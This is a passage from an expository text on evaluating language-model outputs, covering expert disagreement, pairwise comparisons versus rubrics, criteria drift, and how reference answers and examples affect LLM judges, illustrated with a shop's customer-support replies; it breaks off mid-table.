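Professionals broadly agree about what a good spreadsheet looks like, but agreement is harder to reach on research ideas. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers judged 135 research proposals that a Claude model had written in response to 45 prompts. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 (typical LLM output) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher). Baig and colleagues inferred preferences from these scores, so a researcher who gave one proposal a 4 and another a 2 counted as preferring the first. On preferences between proposals for the same prompt, researchers initially agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

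Two additions helped. The researchers rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong, and after scoring alone, they met in pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. People who have just discussed something may agree out of politeness, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not been in the conversation. Agreement reached 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion.

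Fewer than a fifth of the preferences after discussion were held with strong confidence and so passed this filter. Discussion without the filter left agreement at 49%, and strong confidence without discussion gave 59%. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, 30 of them based on a single researcher's preferences, so the rise from 59% to 68% could be chance. Averaging each confident researcher's original scores with their partner's gave 57%, which suggests that the conversations did more than cancel out noise, but this is based on just 44 comparisons.

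Talking plausibly helps, given what the researchers disagreed about. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A short conversation can fix most of those. In another 23% they disagreed about likely results, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, practicality and novelty. A conversation may not resolve these, or a disagreement between two support managers about curtness.

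Baig and colleagues then used the clearest preferences to test AI models. They paired proposals that the same researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion, including proposals written for different prompts, and kept the pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The correct answer for each pair is the proposal the researcher preferred.

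Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would score 77% on this test. Often no other researcher had judged both proposals in a pair, so for each proposal they drew a score at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. They excluded seven ties, and in 77% of the remaining 85 pairs the proposal with the higher score was the "right" one. This figure roughly describes what would happen if a different colleague scored each proposal. Agreement was 83% when they used only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but that left just 50 of the 92 pairs.

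The 77% therefore measures agreement on cases that one researcher already found clear. It doesn't show how often experts can identify the better research project, because nobody carried out the projects. It is still a useful point of comparison for models that predict the same preferences. The best of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%.

In a less successful attempt from the same project, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without asking how confident they were or having them discuss their choices. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the result was probably mostly noise rather than evidence of equal quality. A team should check that its judges can tell good replies from bad ones before it concludes that two versions of its assistant are equally good.

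### Comparisons against rubrics

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts do better by comparing outputs than by working through written criteria. The study involved 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, and 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as summarising a credit agreement or preparing questions for jurors.

The researchers needed documents whose order of quality they knew without relying on comparisons or rubrics. So they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", on six qualities that included precision, completeness and nuance. For each task, a lawyer saw one document from each level. The lawyers alternated between tasks where they compared all three pairs and tasks where they scored each document with a rubric. Legal experts had written a rubric for each of these scoring tasks,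 with points to award and deduct. In total, the lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scorings.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between the pooled ranking and the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of individual pairs in the intended order | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per comparison or scoring | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

To calculate the correlation, Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' verdicts on a task into one ranking, using the Bradley-Terry model for the comparisons and average scores for the rubrics. They then measured how well that ranking matched the intended one, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal. For the second measure, they took each lawyer's verdicts separately and counted how often the lawyer rated the document from the higher level above the other, counting rubric ties as half.

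The gap is large on the first measure and modest on the second, mainly because the first pools many judgments. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons per task, and if 17 independent judges are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons put pairs of levels in the intended order on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the pair. Pooling rubric scores from more lawyers gives a steadier estimate of what the rubric measures, but it doesn't help if the rubric doesn't measure the intended differences. The second measure is more relevant for a team with only one or two experts, and on that measure comparisons have an advantage of about 13 percentage points.

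The lawyers' errors also look fairly independent. Two lawyers who judged the same two levels on the same task agreed 55.3% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from independent judges who are each right 66.9% of the time. But they usually saw different documents, so the agreement rate can't rule out shared reactions to a particular document. It also can't rule out a bias that pushed everyone towards the intended answer.

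Length may have been such a bias. The document from the higher level was longer in 99.3% of the pairs. The lawyers matched the intended order only 67% of the time, so they weren't simply choosing the longer document. To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons, with the "excellent" document unchanged and the weaker one rewritten to be longer than the "excellent" one. The "excellent" document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

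If length helped the "excellent" documents in the first round as much as it hurt them in the second, they would win about 57% of the time at equal length, and length would account for about two-thirds of their original advantage. This estimate may overstate the effect of length, since a longer legal memo can also contain more useful analysis, and the rewritten documents may have been better. Nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between the methods would remain.

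When comparing documents, lawyers with at least 20 years in practice put only 55.7% of pairs in the intended order, against 74.6% for those with three years or less. The junior group was very small, but senior lawyers would probably have noticed if the "excellent" documents really were better. Perhaps they are less impressed by long documents, or perhaps telling a model to be excellent doesn't reliably produce what an experienced partner would call excellent.

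Ranking three documents per task is also an easy version of the problem. With three items and no ties, the correlation for a task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring documents in a perfect ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5. The levels differed on all six qualities at once, whereas real outputs are usually better on some qualities and worse on others, like the curt but accurate reply A and the pleasant but wrong reply B. Yang and colleagues tested documents with mixed strengths, and comparisons kept a similar advantage, but the judge was GPT-5.4 rather than a lawyer.

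Finally, the rubrics were ready-made, one for each task. When Yang and colleagues compared two documents from different levels on the same criterion, both had received the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. Most of the criteria they sampled concerned completeness. A rubric that gives a point for mentioning a deadline will give it to both a subtle memo and a clumsy one that mention the deadline. Rubrics written to pick up subtlety might have done much better.

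I expect the time saved to carry over to other work more reliably than the gain in accuracy, although some of the speed may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer document. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a rubric is better than a quick comparison just because experts wrote it.

### Whether the best is good enough

In the Bradley-Terry example, C came first even though it is well over the shop's word limit. The scores depend only on how often each reply beat the others, so they would look the same whether all three replies were excellent or all three failed the shop's standards.

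It helps to have a fixed point of comparison. GDPval compared every model's work with a human professional's, so a win meant more than beating another model. Work that loses to a professional's can still be usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could have used it. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, for mistakes such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's.

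A win rate counts all of those losses equally. If the shop's new assistant won 70% of its comparisons but invented a refund policy in 3% of its replies, it would rank above a duller version that never invented one. The shop would need to check for such errors separately.

It could also include in its comparisons a reply that the managers had already agreed was just good enough to send. Replies that usually beat it would probably be acceptable, though a charming one with the wrong refund limit might win too. Somebody would still have to compare each new draft with another reply, which takes even longer than reading each draft once. Comparisons are therefore better suited to choosing between versions of the assistant than to approving individual replies.

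The easiest remedy is to ask each manager, after every choice, whether she would send the reply she picked. She has already read both replies, so answering takes only a few seconds. If she prefers C to B but wouldn't send either, the shop learns that C isn't good enough to send, which it couldn't have learned from any number of further comparisons.

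## Reading outputs before fixing the criteria

When a manager says she wouldn't send a reply, the shop learns that something is wrong with it. If she also writes down what is wrong, the shop has the start of a criterion. Someone thought of the shop's existing criteria of accuracy, tone and length before reading many replies. Lists made this way tend to leave out mistakes nobody imagined the assistant would make.

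### The study that named criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) after watching people revise their criteria while trying out EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automated checks.

A developer gives EvalGen the prompt she wants to test and a batch of outputs. GPT-4 suggests yes-or-no criteria based on the prompt, which she can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks, either as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, she marks outputs as good or bad. EvalGen runs the candidate checks on the outputs and, for each criterion, keeps the one that best matches her marks by failing many of the outputs she called bad and few of those she called good. A report then shows her how close the match is. She can also start by marking at least five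 outputs before she sees any criteria.

Nine practitioners who had built products on LLMs tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The researchers supplied a task in which an LLM had to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from a tweet and describe each in a sentence, without treating hashtags as entities. Seven participants began with criteria and two began by marking outputs.

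Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they decided it was enough if most were. Another participant couldn't decide whether the rule about hashtags allowed the LLM to list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike". One who had started with criteria regretted it and said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. When Shankar and colleagues asked participants whether the finished checks matched their grades, the answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. People gave low scores mainly because they were still unsure of their own criteria.

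Shankar and colleagues concluded that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged outputs. They doubted that more time would solve this, because participants had adapted their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. They compared the process to a court refining its standards as new cases arrive.

This is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people who spent less than an hour on a task that most of them had never seen. Some of the changes probably happened just because people were learning what the task involved. Nobody checked whether the later criteria were better than the earlier ones. The phenomenon is less surprising than its name suggests, since teachers often revise their rubrics as they mark, and Sadler had long argued that some criteria emerge only from the work being judged.

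### What later studies found

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for three prompts each. Participants first wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then read three outputs and revised or added to their lists.

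The experts could specify a good deal before seeing any outputs. One dietitian required recommended cereals to contain less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. But the experts noticed things they had missed when they read the outputs. The dietitians had written no criteria about whether an output was easy to understand, and afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2. After an output recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a rule against recommending either.

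The study supports the claim that people revise their lists of criteria after reading outputs. It gives less support to the stronger claim that criteria depend entirely on outputs, since a dietitian's sugar limit comes from dietary science and would apply to any cereal.

In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues (2025) gave six people 50 outputs from a chatbot that takes down hospital patients' details. The participants started with their own expectations and added criteria when they read something those expectations didn't cover. They found it much easier to spot a bad output than to explain why it was bad. One participant stopped at a reply containing "it sucks", paused, then said only that the chatbot shouldn't talk like that.

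People can also change a verdict without changing their criteria. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated research ideas out of ten in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared in both rounds, and its two sets of ratings had a reliability of only 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. One person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the change was clearly more than noise. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance, and the weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not detectably change.

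Zhang and colleagues call this drift, but their figures fit ordinary inconsistency at least as well. They also supplied the eight qualities that people rated, so nobody could add a new one, and adding one was the most useful kind of change in the other studies. If a manager reverses a verdict, the shop should ask her why before it rewrites the criteria.

### From twenty replies to a new criterion

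The usual remedy is to read outputs first and derive the criteria from what goes wrong. Hamel Husain, who has helped more than 30 companies set up their evaluations, described a widely used version in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (2024). The team finds the person whose judgement matters most for the product, such as a customer service director for a support chatbot, and collects a varied set of interactions. If the team has too few real interactions, an LLM can write user requests, but the system being tested must write the replies.

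The expert then passes or fails each output based on whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, and writes a critique explaining the verdict in enough detail for a new employee to understand. Husain rejects scores from 1 to 5 at this stage because people don't know what to do about a 3, while choosing between pass and fail makes experts work out what they expect. He starts with about 30 examples and continues until he stops seeing new kinds of failure.

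Husain now teaches a course on evaluation with Shreya Shankar, the EvalGen study's lead author, so their advice is not independent support for its conclusions. In their FAQ, *AI Evals*, they warn that reviewers who start with a rubric can overlook problems outside it while checking each item. They tell reviewers to write free-form notes on what looks wrong from the user's point of view, including problems that aren't the model's fault, and to leave the causes for later. The reviewers then group similar notes and count them.

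Suppose the support manager at the kettle shop reads twenty replies to different refund requests. The ninth customer asks whether she must send her toaster back. The draft reply approves the refund and says when the money will arrive, but doesn't answer her question. The manager fails it and writes, "This never says what to do with the toaster. We need it back, and she'll have to write to us again to find out how to return it."

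She then realises that she has been passing replies with the same gap, which was easy to miss when customers hadn't asked. She goes back over the first eight and changes three of them from pass to fail. Two more turn up later. By the end she has passed nine replies and failed eleven, for these reasons:

| What went wrong | Replies |
|---|---|
| Doesn't say how to return the item | 6 |
| Gives the wrong refund limit | 2 |
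| Rambles | 2 |
| Hints that the customer broke the item | 1 |

The most common fault was not on anyone's list. It also appears in all three original kettle replies, none of which tells the customer what to do with the kettle. The reference answer that the shop could have made by correcting reply B has the same fault, so a grader comparing drafts with it would have missed the fault too.

A criterion written from a group of notes can fail good replies. "The reply says how to return the item" would fail a reply that correctly refuses a refund, or one that lets the customer keep a cheap item. A better version is "If the shop wants the item back, the reply says how to return it." *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for building LLM graders, makes a similar point about scoring in general, that criteria found by reading outputs have to separate good outputs from bad ones and together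 cover every input. The manager should therefore try the new criterion on the nine replies she passed as well as the six that prompted it.

How she groups the notes also matters. In his 2024 guide, Husain sorted failures by root cause, which tells engineers what to fix. For writing criteria, grouping failures by what is wrong with the reply is better. The return instructions might be missing because the assistant never received them or because it ignored them, but either way the customer doesn't know how to make the return.

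A language model can help with the grouping. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a panel of four LLMs used model-generated failure categories to label 117 records of AI agents at work. The panel's labels agreed fairly well with those of four software engineers (a kappa of 0.725, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although this was for broad areas of failure rather than fine distinctions. Husain and Shankar still want a person to annotate the first 30 records alone, because a model's early guesses could influence what the person notices.

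### Experts who edit the developers' list

Many teams will be tempted to save their experts' time by drafting the criteria themselves and asking the experts to correct them. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that did this. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks in 2025 with three developers at a university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching.

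The developers drafted criteria from best-practice guides found online, and recognised that the result was generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid teaching experts. The experts edited the draft, compared some of the chatbot's outputs with an LLM judge's scores, and finally used the chatbot themselves.

Most of the experts' changes were minor, such as clarifying wording and adjusting scales. When they disagreed with the judge's scores, they tried to explain the criteria better. They never restructured the list. The researchers think this is because the experts couldn't change a criterion and immediately see how the scores changed. Using the chatbot didn't lead to major changes either. Several experts also lost track of the task, because they were judging criteria that an LLM would use to judge a chatbot. One said, "It took me a minute to figure out what we were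 actually doing."

The edits may well have been small because a finished-looking list discouraged people from asking what was missing, rather than because the draft was already good. The developers had found the draft generic, and the dietitians and mathematics teachers who started from a blank page in the earlier experiment wrote much more specific criteria. That comparison is loose, since the experts and tasks were different.

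One expert said she kept thinking about what she wanted from the chatbot and had to remind herself to consider the criteria. This was a distraction in the workshop, but it is the most useful thing an expert can think about when a team is still working out its criteria. The kettle shop would probably learn more by giving its manager twenty replies and a blank column for notes than by asking her to improve a definition of "friendly".

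### One expert or several

Husain wants a single expert to set the standard. He argues that people in a company disagree about what is acceptable, and that one person's verdicts are more consistent and spare the team endless arguments. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), an entry in the FAQ he writes with Shankar, calls this person a "benevolent dictator" and recommends one for most small and medium-sized companies. It makes an exception for organisations that work across several fields or cultures. It adds that if a team seems to need five experts to judge one interaction, the team may be trying to make its product do too much.

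Relying on one expert hides disagreement, though, and the disagreement may be about something important. In the *MetricMate* study, one participant wanted the hospital chatbot to skip remarks such as "I am sorry you are not feeling well", while two others valued them as empathy. If the hospital had asked only the first participant, its chatbot would have left out these remarks, and the hospital wouldn't have known that others valued them.

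Much depends on who is judging, and another sensible expert could reverse these two verdicts from Husain's own examples. He passes an assistant that cancels a customer's flight without asking for confirmation, although he calls this a "critical oversight" in his critique. He fails one that tells a customer who can't log in to reset the password, partly because it shows no empathy.

One expert isn't always consistent, either. Phillip Carter was the expert for a tool at the software company Honeycomb that turns plain-English questions into database queries. When he compared his critiques with an LLM judge's, he realised, "I wasn't being consistent about how I judged certain edge cases".

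Experts also miss things that matter to users. In the nutrition experiment, people who had consulted dietitians asked for clear layouts and food within their budget. They wrote an average of 1.8 criteria about visual formatting before seeing any outputs, while the dietitians wrote none. Husain partly agrees, since he tells teams that rely on their leaders' judgement to check it regularly against user feedback.

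The dispute becomes smaller once a team separates noticing problems from deciding what to do about them. Several people can read the same twenty replies and make notes independently, and one of them can then decide which complaints become criteria. At the kettle shop, the support manager can still make that decision, but someone who handles returned parcels would probably have noticed the missing instructions first. If a second manager fails every curt reply that the first one passes, the shop is better off finding out before it builds a grader on the first manager's verdicts.

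### Criteria that excuse the system

Letting a system's outputs shape the criteria for judging it is risky because the criteria can come to describe what the system already does. If the assistant never apologises, for example, a manager who reads fifty of its replies may stop expecting an apology.

In the EvalGen study, two participants similarly stopped requiring every entity to be a proper noun and accepted outputs in which most were, apparently because the LLM kept falling short. Lowering the standard for an existing criterion is different from adding a forgotten criterion or deciding whether "Nike" counts as a hashtag, changes that usually make grading better. A lower standard needs a reason that would convince someone who had never seen the outputs, such as "customers don't mind this". The assistant's inability to meet the original standard is a reason to improve the assistant.

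Good outputs can mislead people too. A dietitian read an output that began by saying the product was a poor choice, then added a criterion that outputs should say right away whether a product is ideal. Szymanski and colleagues asked whether such changes were real drift or "overfitting", which is when a model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. The dietitian may have recognised a good idea or just described the output in front of her.

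The developers of the teaching chatbot took a different risk. When most scores on a criterion were perfect, they suspected it was unimportant and tried another. This makes sense for comparing two models, since a criterion that both always meet doesn't distinguish them. But even if the kettle shop's assistant gave the right refund limit in every reply this month, the shop would want to know if it stopped next month.

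*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) roughly quantifies the trade-off. Its method refines an initial rubric using experts' written comments on documents, and an LLM judge then compares the result with a reference rubric. The refined rubrics covered more of the important criteria in five of six fields and no fewer in the sixth. On average, they also included slightly more excessive or inappropriate criteria. The refinement seems worthwhile, provided that somebody removes those criteria.

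Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts for criteria before they see any outputs, to protect against overfitting. This conflicts with Husain and Shankar's advice, but a team can get most of the benefit of both. The manager could answer three or four refund requests herself before reading any drafts, then set her answers aside. She would very likely tell the customers how to return their items. After reading the assistant's drafts and making her notes, she can compare the drafts with her own answers and look for anything the assistant always leaves out. This comparison helps because an omission common to every draft is particularly hard to spot by reading the drafts alone.

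The shop should also keep some replies unread until it has written the criteria. The manager then passes or fails these replies as before, and someone else applies the criteria to them. A reply that meets the criteria but that she fails points to a missing criterion. A criterion that rules out replies she is happy to send may have come from one odd case. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) used a similar check when sorting users' reports of failures in open-source LLMs. Two people built the categories from a random 20% of the reports, and the team then tested them on unused reports until no new categories appeared.

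Even then, small samples miss rare mistakes. If 5% of replies contain a particular mistake, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. With 100 replies, which Husain and Shankar suggest as a minimum, the chance falls below 1%. But a sample of 100 would still miss a mistake that occurs in 1% of replies 37% of the time. If that mistake could be serious, such as promising a refund on an item the shop never sold, the shop should write requests designed to provoke it instead of relying on a random sample.

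Whenever the criteria change, the shop should save a dated version with the reply that prompted the change and the reason for it. Otherwise its scores will soon be impossible to compare. Of the manager's 20 replies, 15 would have passed under the old criteria but only 9 pass under the new ones, because 6 of the 11 failures were only missing return instructions. Suppose the developers then improve the assistant and 12 of 20 new replies pass under the new criteria. This looks like a decline from 15, but the pass rate under the same criteria has risen from 45% to 60%.

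The shop therefore needs to regrade the old replies whenever it adopts a new version of the criteria. For a new criterion this can be quick, because the manager only has to check the replies that she had passed. Software can help. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that searches earlier records each time a reviewer identifies a new kind of failure. The shop should also keep the criteria fixed while it compares two versions of the assistant, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the version they prefer.

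Regrading doesn't help if the manager has become more generous while the written criteria stayed the same. The shop can detect this with the old drafts it slips into her pile to test her consistency, by checking whether she now passes more of them than before. Zhang and colleagues used their repeated research idea in much the same way. Between rounds, they tuned an LLM to the researchers' first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the score for the repeated idea, which hadn't changed, rose by 0.44 points. Subtracting that rise left a difference of about −0.16, with a margin of error wide enough to allow a real gain or loss of nearly half a point. They couldn't measure it more precisely with only one repeated item per person. A shop that repeats five or ten replies in every batch should get a steadier estimate, as long as the manager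 doesn't recognise them.

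## Specifying quality by example

The support manager gave the kettle shop a new criterion by reading twenty replies. She also sorted them into nine she would send and eleven she wouldn't, with a reason for each failure. The shop can show these examples to whoever grades the next batch, whether a new employee or an LLM judge.

Examples are most useful for qualities that are hard to put into words. A new employee at a shop who reads three friendly replies to customers will probably learn more about the shop's tone than she would from a definition of "friendly". But if all three replies also open with an apology, name the product and run to about 40 words, she has to guess which of these features the manager cares about.

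### What graders do with examples

A grader with a reference answer compares the output with it and has to decide which differences matter. For open-ended requests graded by a person, *Building evals* (Albert, 2024) reduces this guesswork by replacing the reference answer with instructions. For a workout request, for instance, the instructions require at least 50 repetitions of pulling leg exercises, "such as deadlifts, but not such as squats", and make a warm-up optional. The instructions still include examples, but they also state the requirement that the examples illustrate.

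Graded samples can instead define the levels of a scale. The shop picks a sample reply for each tone score from 1 to 5, and the grader gives a new reply the score of the sample it most resembles in tone. The samples are usually replies to other customers, so the grader has to ignore their topics and compare only how they treat the customer.

A contrasting pair shows the grader a good answer and a bad one, and the grader has to work out what makes the bad one bad. This is easy if the two differ in only one respect. Reply B and its corrected version differ only in the refund limit, so the limit must be the problem. Replies A and C differ in length, warmth and detail, so a grader who knows only that the manager preferred C could draw several conclusions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gave a GPT-4o judge a correct and an incorrect answer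 to each question. The judge agreed with one human rater on 90.2% of 235 responses and with another on 86.0%, though these figures don't show how much the incorrect answers helped.

Finally, a team can put demonstrations in an LLM judge's prompt. Each consists of an input, an output and the score a person gave the output. The judge has to infer from perhaps three demonstrations what the person values and how strict they are, then score new outputs the same way.

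### How much a reference answer helps

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested reference answers with 11 open-source LLM judges. They used five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two outputs, and counted how often the judges agreed with those choices. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the references. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

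Adding a reference to existing prompts raised average accuracy only slightly, from 72.3% to 74.0% with one prompt and from 72.5% to 74.8% with another. Shi and colleagues then wrote two prompts that explain how to use the reference. In RefEval, the judge decides which output follows the instruction better, using the reference to check facts and to see what a successful answer looks like. In RefMatch, the judge picks the output closer to the reference in meaning and style. RefEval reached 79.1% and RefMatch 77.7%, compared with 73.7% for the researchers' own prompt without a reference. The explanation seems to have helped at least as much as the reference itself.

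Weak judges gained most from references. With RefEval, Llama-3-8B improved from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%. GPT-4o, using its own answers as references, scored 87.6% with RefEval, compared with 86.8% without a reference and only 84.6% with RefMatch. A strong judge can often tell which output is better, and telling it to look for resemblance to a reference may stop it from using that ability.

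The quality of the reference matters too. On four of the datasets, Llama-3.1-70B scored 85.6% with GPT-4o's references, 83.4% with references from a small model, Tulu-2-7B, and 83.2% with none. On a dataset designed to trick judges, GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval rose from 86.8% to 88.4% after people corrected its references.

*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in creative and professional writing. The researchers had 36 annotators with writing backgrounds score LLM outputs for 200 tasks, then checked how often a GPT-5.2 judge ranked two outputs in the same order as the annotators. The judge's full prompt contained a rubric, a set of "traits" and a reference text, and the researchers removed each in turn.

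| Judge's prompt | Filling a gap in a text | Expanding an outline | Revising a draft | Writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| Without the reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Guessing would give 50%, so without a reference the judge was almost useless at judging text written from scratch. The figures look like counts out of 50 pairs, so small differences are unreliable, but removing the reference lowered accuracy the most on all four kinds of task.

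The way Feng and colleagues built the tasks probably explains much of this. They started with finished texts, mostly by professionals, and then wrote instructions to fit them. For writing from scratch in English, the reference was on average 24 times as long as the instruction, so it could contain much of what the task required but the instruction left out. They also designed the prompt to include all three parts, so a prompt designed to work without a reference might have done better than 56%.

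A refund request has a similar gap, because the customer's email doesn't mention the shop's 30-day limit. A reference that states the limit gives the judge that fact. If the judge's prompt already includes the refund policy, a reference will probably add less.

### When the judge copies the wrong feature

Suppose the shop asks a conscientious employee for a model answer and she supplies reply C, which is accurate and warm but far too long. The shop gives it to an LLM judge as the reference. The assistant then writes a new draft:

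> Reply D: "I'm sorry the kettle wasn't right for you. You're within our 30-day refund period, so I've approved your refund. Please post the kettle back using the attached label. The money will arrive in 5 to 7 business days."

Reply D is correct, friendly and 38 words long, and unlike the earlier replies, it tells the customer what to do with the kettle. If the judge compares it with a correct but rambling 150-word draft, the draft has a good chance of winning, because its length is one of its most obvious similarities to reply C. The shop's scores would then rise as its replies got longer.

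A false reply can even score higher on resemblance, just as reply B scored higher than reply A on shared words. A draft that copied reply C but changed the refund period to 60 days would resemble C far more closely than D does.

RefEval would probably do better here, because the judge has to check facts and prefer brief answers. But Shi and colleagues also tell the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. Reply C has no return instructions, so the judge might mark D down for including them, even though they are its most useful sentence. The shop should shorten C and add the missing instructions before using it. It could also attach a note saying that replies must match C's facts and warmth but can be much shorter.

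Factual errors in the reference are a bigger problem, because it is hard to predict how they will affect the judge's grading. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), researchers gave LLM graders deliberately false solutions. The graders still ranked students' answers fairly well. For Gemini, the rank correlation with human marks was 0.845 without a solution and 0.744 with a false one. But graders gave almost no marks to some correct answers that differed from the false solution, because of that difference.

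Judges can also ignore a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers to factual questions and found that judges often failed to follow references that conflicted with what they had learned in training. If the shop cuts its refund period to 14 days and forgets to update its references, it can't count on the judge to follow them or to notice the mistake.

### Demonstrations and rescaling

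If an LLM judge's scores don't match people's, a team can show the judge examples of human scores or adjust its scores afterwards with a formula. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tried both on 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The judges scored each answer from 0 to 2 for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

Before sarvam-m, a model designed for Indian languages, was trained as a judge, its scores had a correlation of 0.106 with human scores. The best version trained on human judgements reached 0.136 without demonstrations, and a trained version with three human-rated demonstrations in its prompt reached 0.184.

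The researchers rescaled a trained judge's scores for each criterion by stretching and shifting them to fit human scores on a sample of answers. The resulting correlation with human scores never reached 0.184, and with fewer than about 40 sample answers, rescaling made the correlation worse. Stretching and shifting can't change the order in which a judge ranks answers on a criterion, or improve its correlation with human scores on that criterion. If a judge scores three replies 1, 2 and 3 and the manager thinks the first is the best, doubling the scores or adding a point to each still leaves the first reply with the lowest score.

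Rescaling can still correct a judge that is too harsh or too generous. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that two LLM graders whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Rescaling a grader's scores using 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that rescaling can remove. The kettle shop should therefore check whether its judge ranks replies badly or marks them all too high, because rescaling fixes only the second problem.

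Most of the improvement in Mukherjee's experiment came from the demonstrations. Untrained sarvam-m with up to three demonstrations also reached 0.184, although its scores for completeness didn't improve, while the trained version improved on all four criteria. Demonstrations raised another model, Gemma 3, from 0.124 to 0.166, but barely helped a third, Aya Expanse, which went from 0.011 to 0.019. Even 0.184 is a weak correlation. The dataset merges its human raters into one pool, so it is unclear how well one person would have predicted another's scores.

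Demonstrations can also make results worse. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B score essays on separate criteria, with and without three graded essays and some extra context. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match. Adding the examples and context improved GPT-4o's agreement with human graders on every criterion. But for one essay question, it significantly reduced Llama's agreement on three of the five criteria, including word choice, where tau fell from 0.547 to 0.507. Because the examples and context were added together, the context may have caused the drop.

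When Huynh and colleagues tested how well models followed instructions, the examples came from different instructions, each with its own list of yes-or-no questions. The examples changed agreement little: it rose from 0.464 to 0.471 for GPT-4o and fell from 0.445 to 0.426 for Llama. To grade refund replies, the shop should probably use refund replies as examples rather than its best emails about late deliveries.

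Examples can change the kinds of mistakes a judge makes without making it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark 600 answers to hard questions as correct or incorrect, using the right answers as a reference. Longer prompts with more instructions and examples hardly affected accuracy, but wrong answers that the judges accepted made up 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. A team that tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice that its judge had begun to reject more correct answers.

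In the same study, longer prompts made almost no difference to ratings of how positive or negative a sentence was. They improved toxicity ratings, largely because judges had misused a scale from −3 to 3 until the prompt explained it. Examples may also help partly by showing judges what the numbers mean.

### When judges agree with each other

A team without human-rated examples might ask several LLM judges to score its outputs and trust the scores if the judges agree. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by having five LLM judges and three human raters score 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

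| Criterion | Two LLM judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
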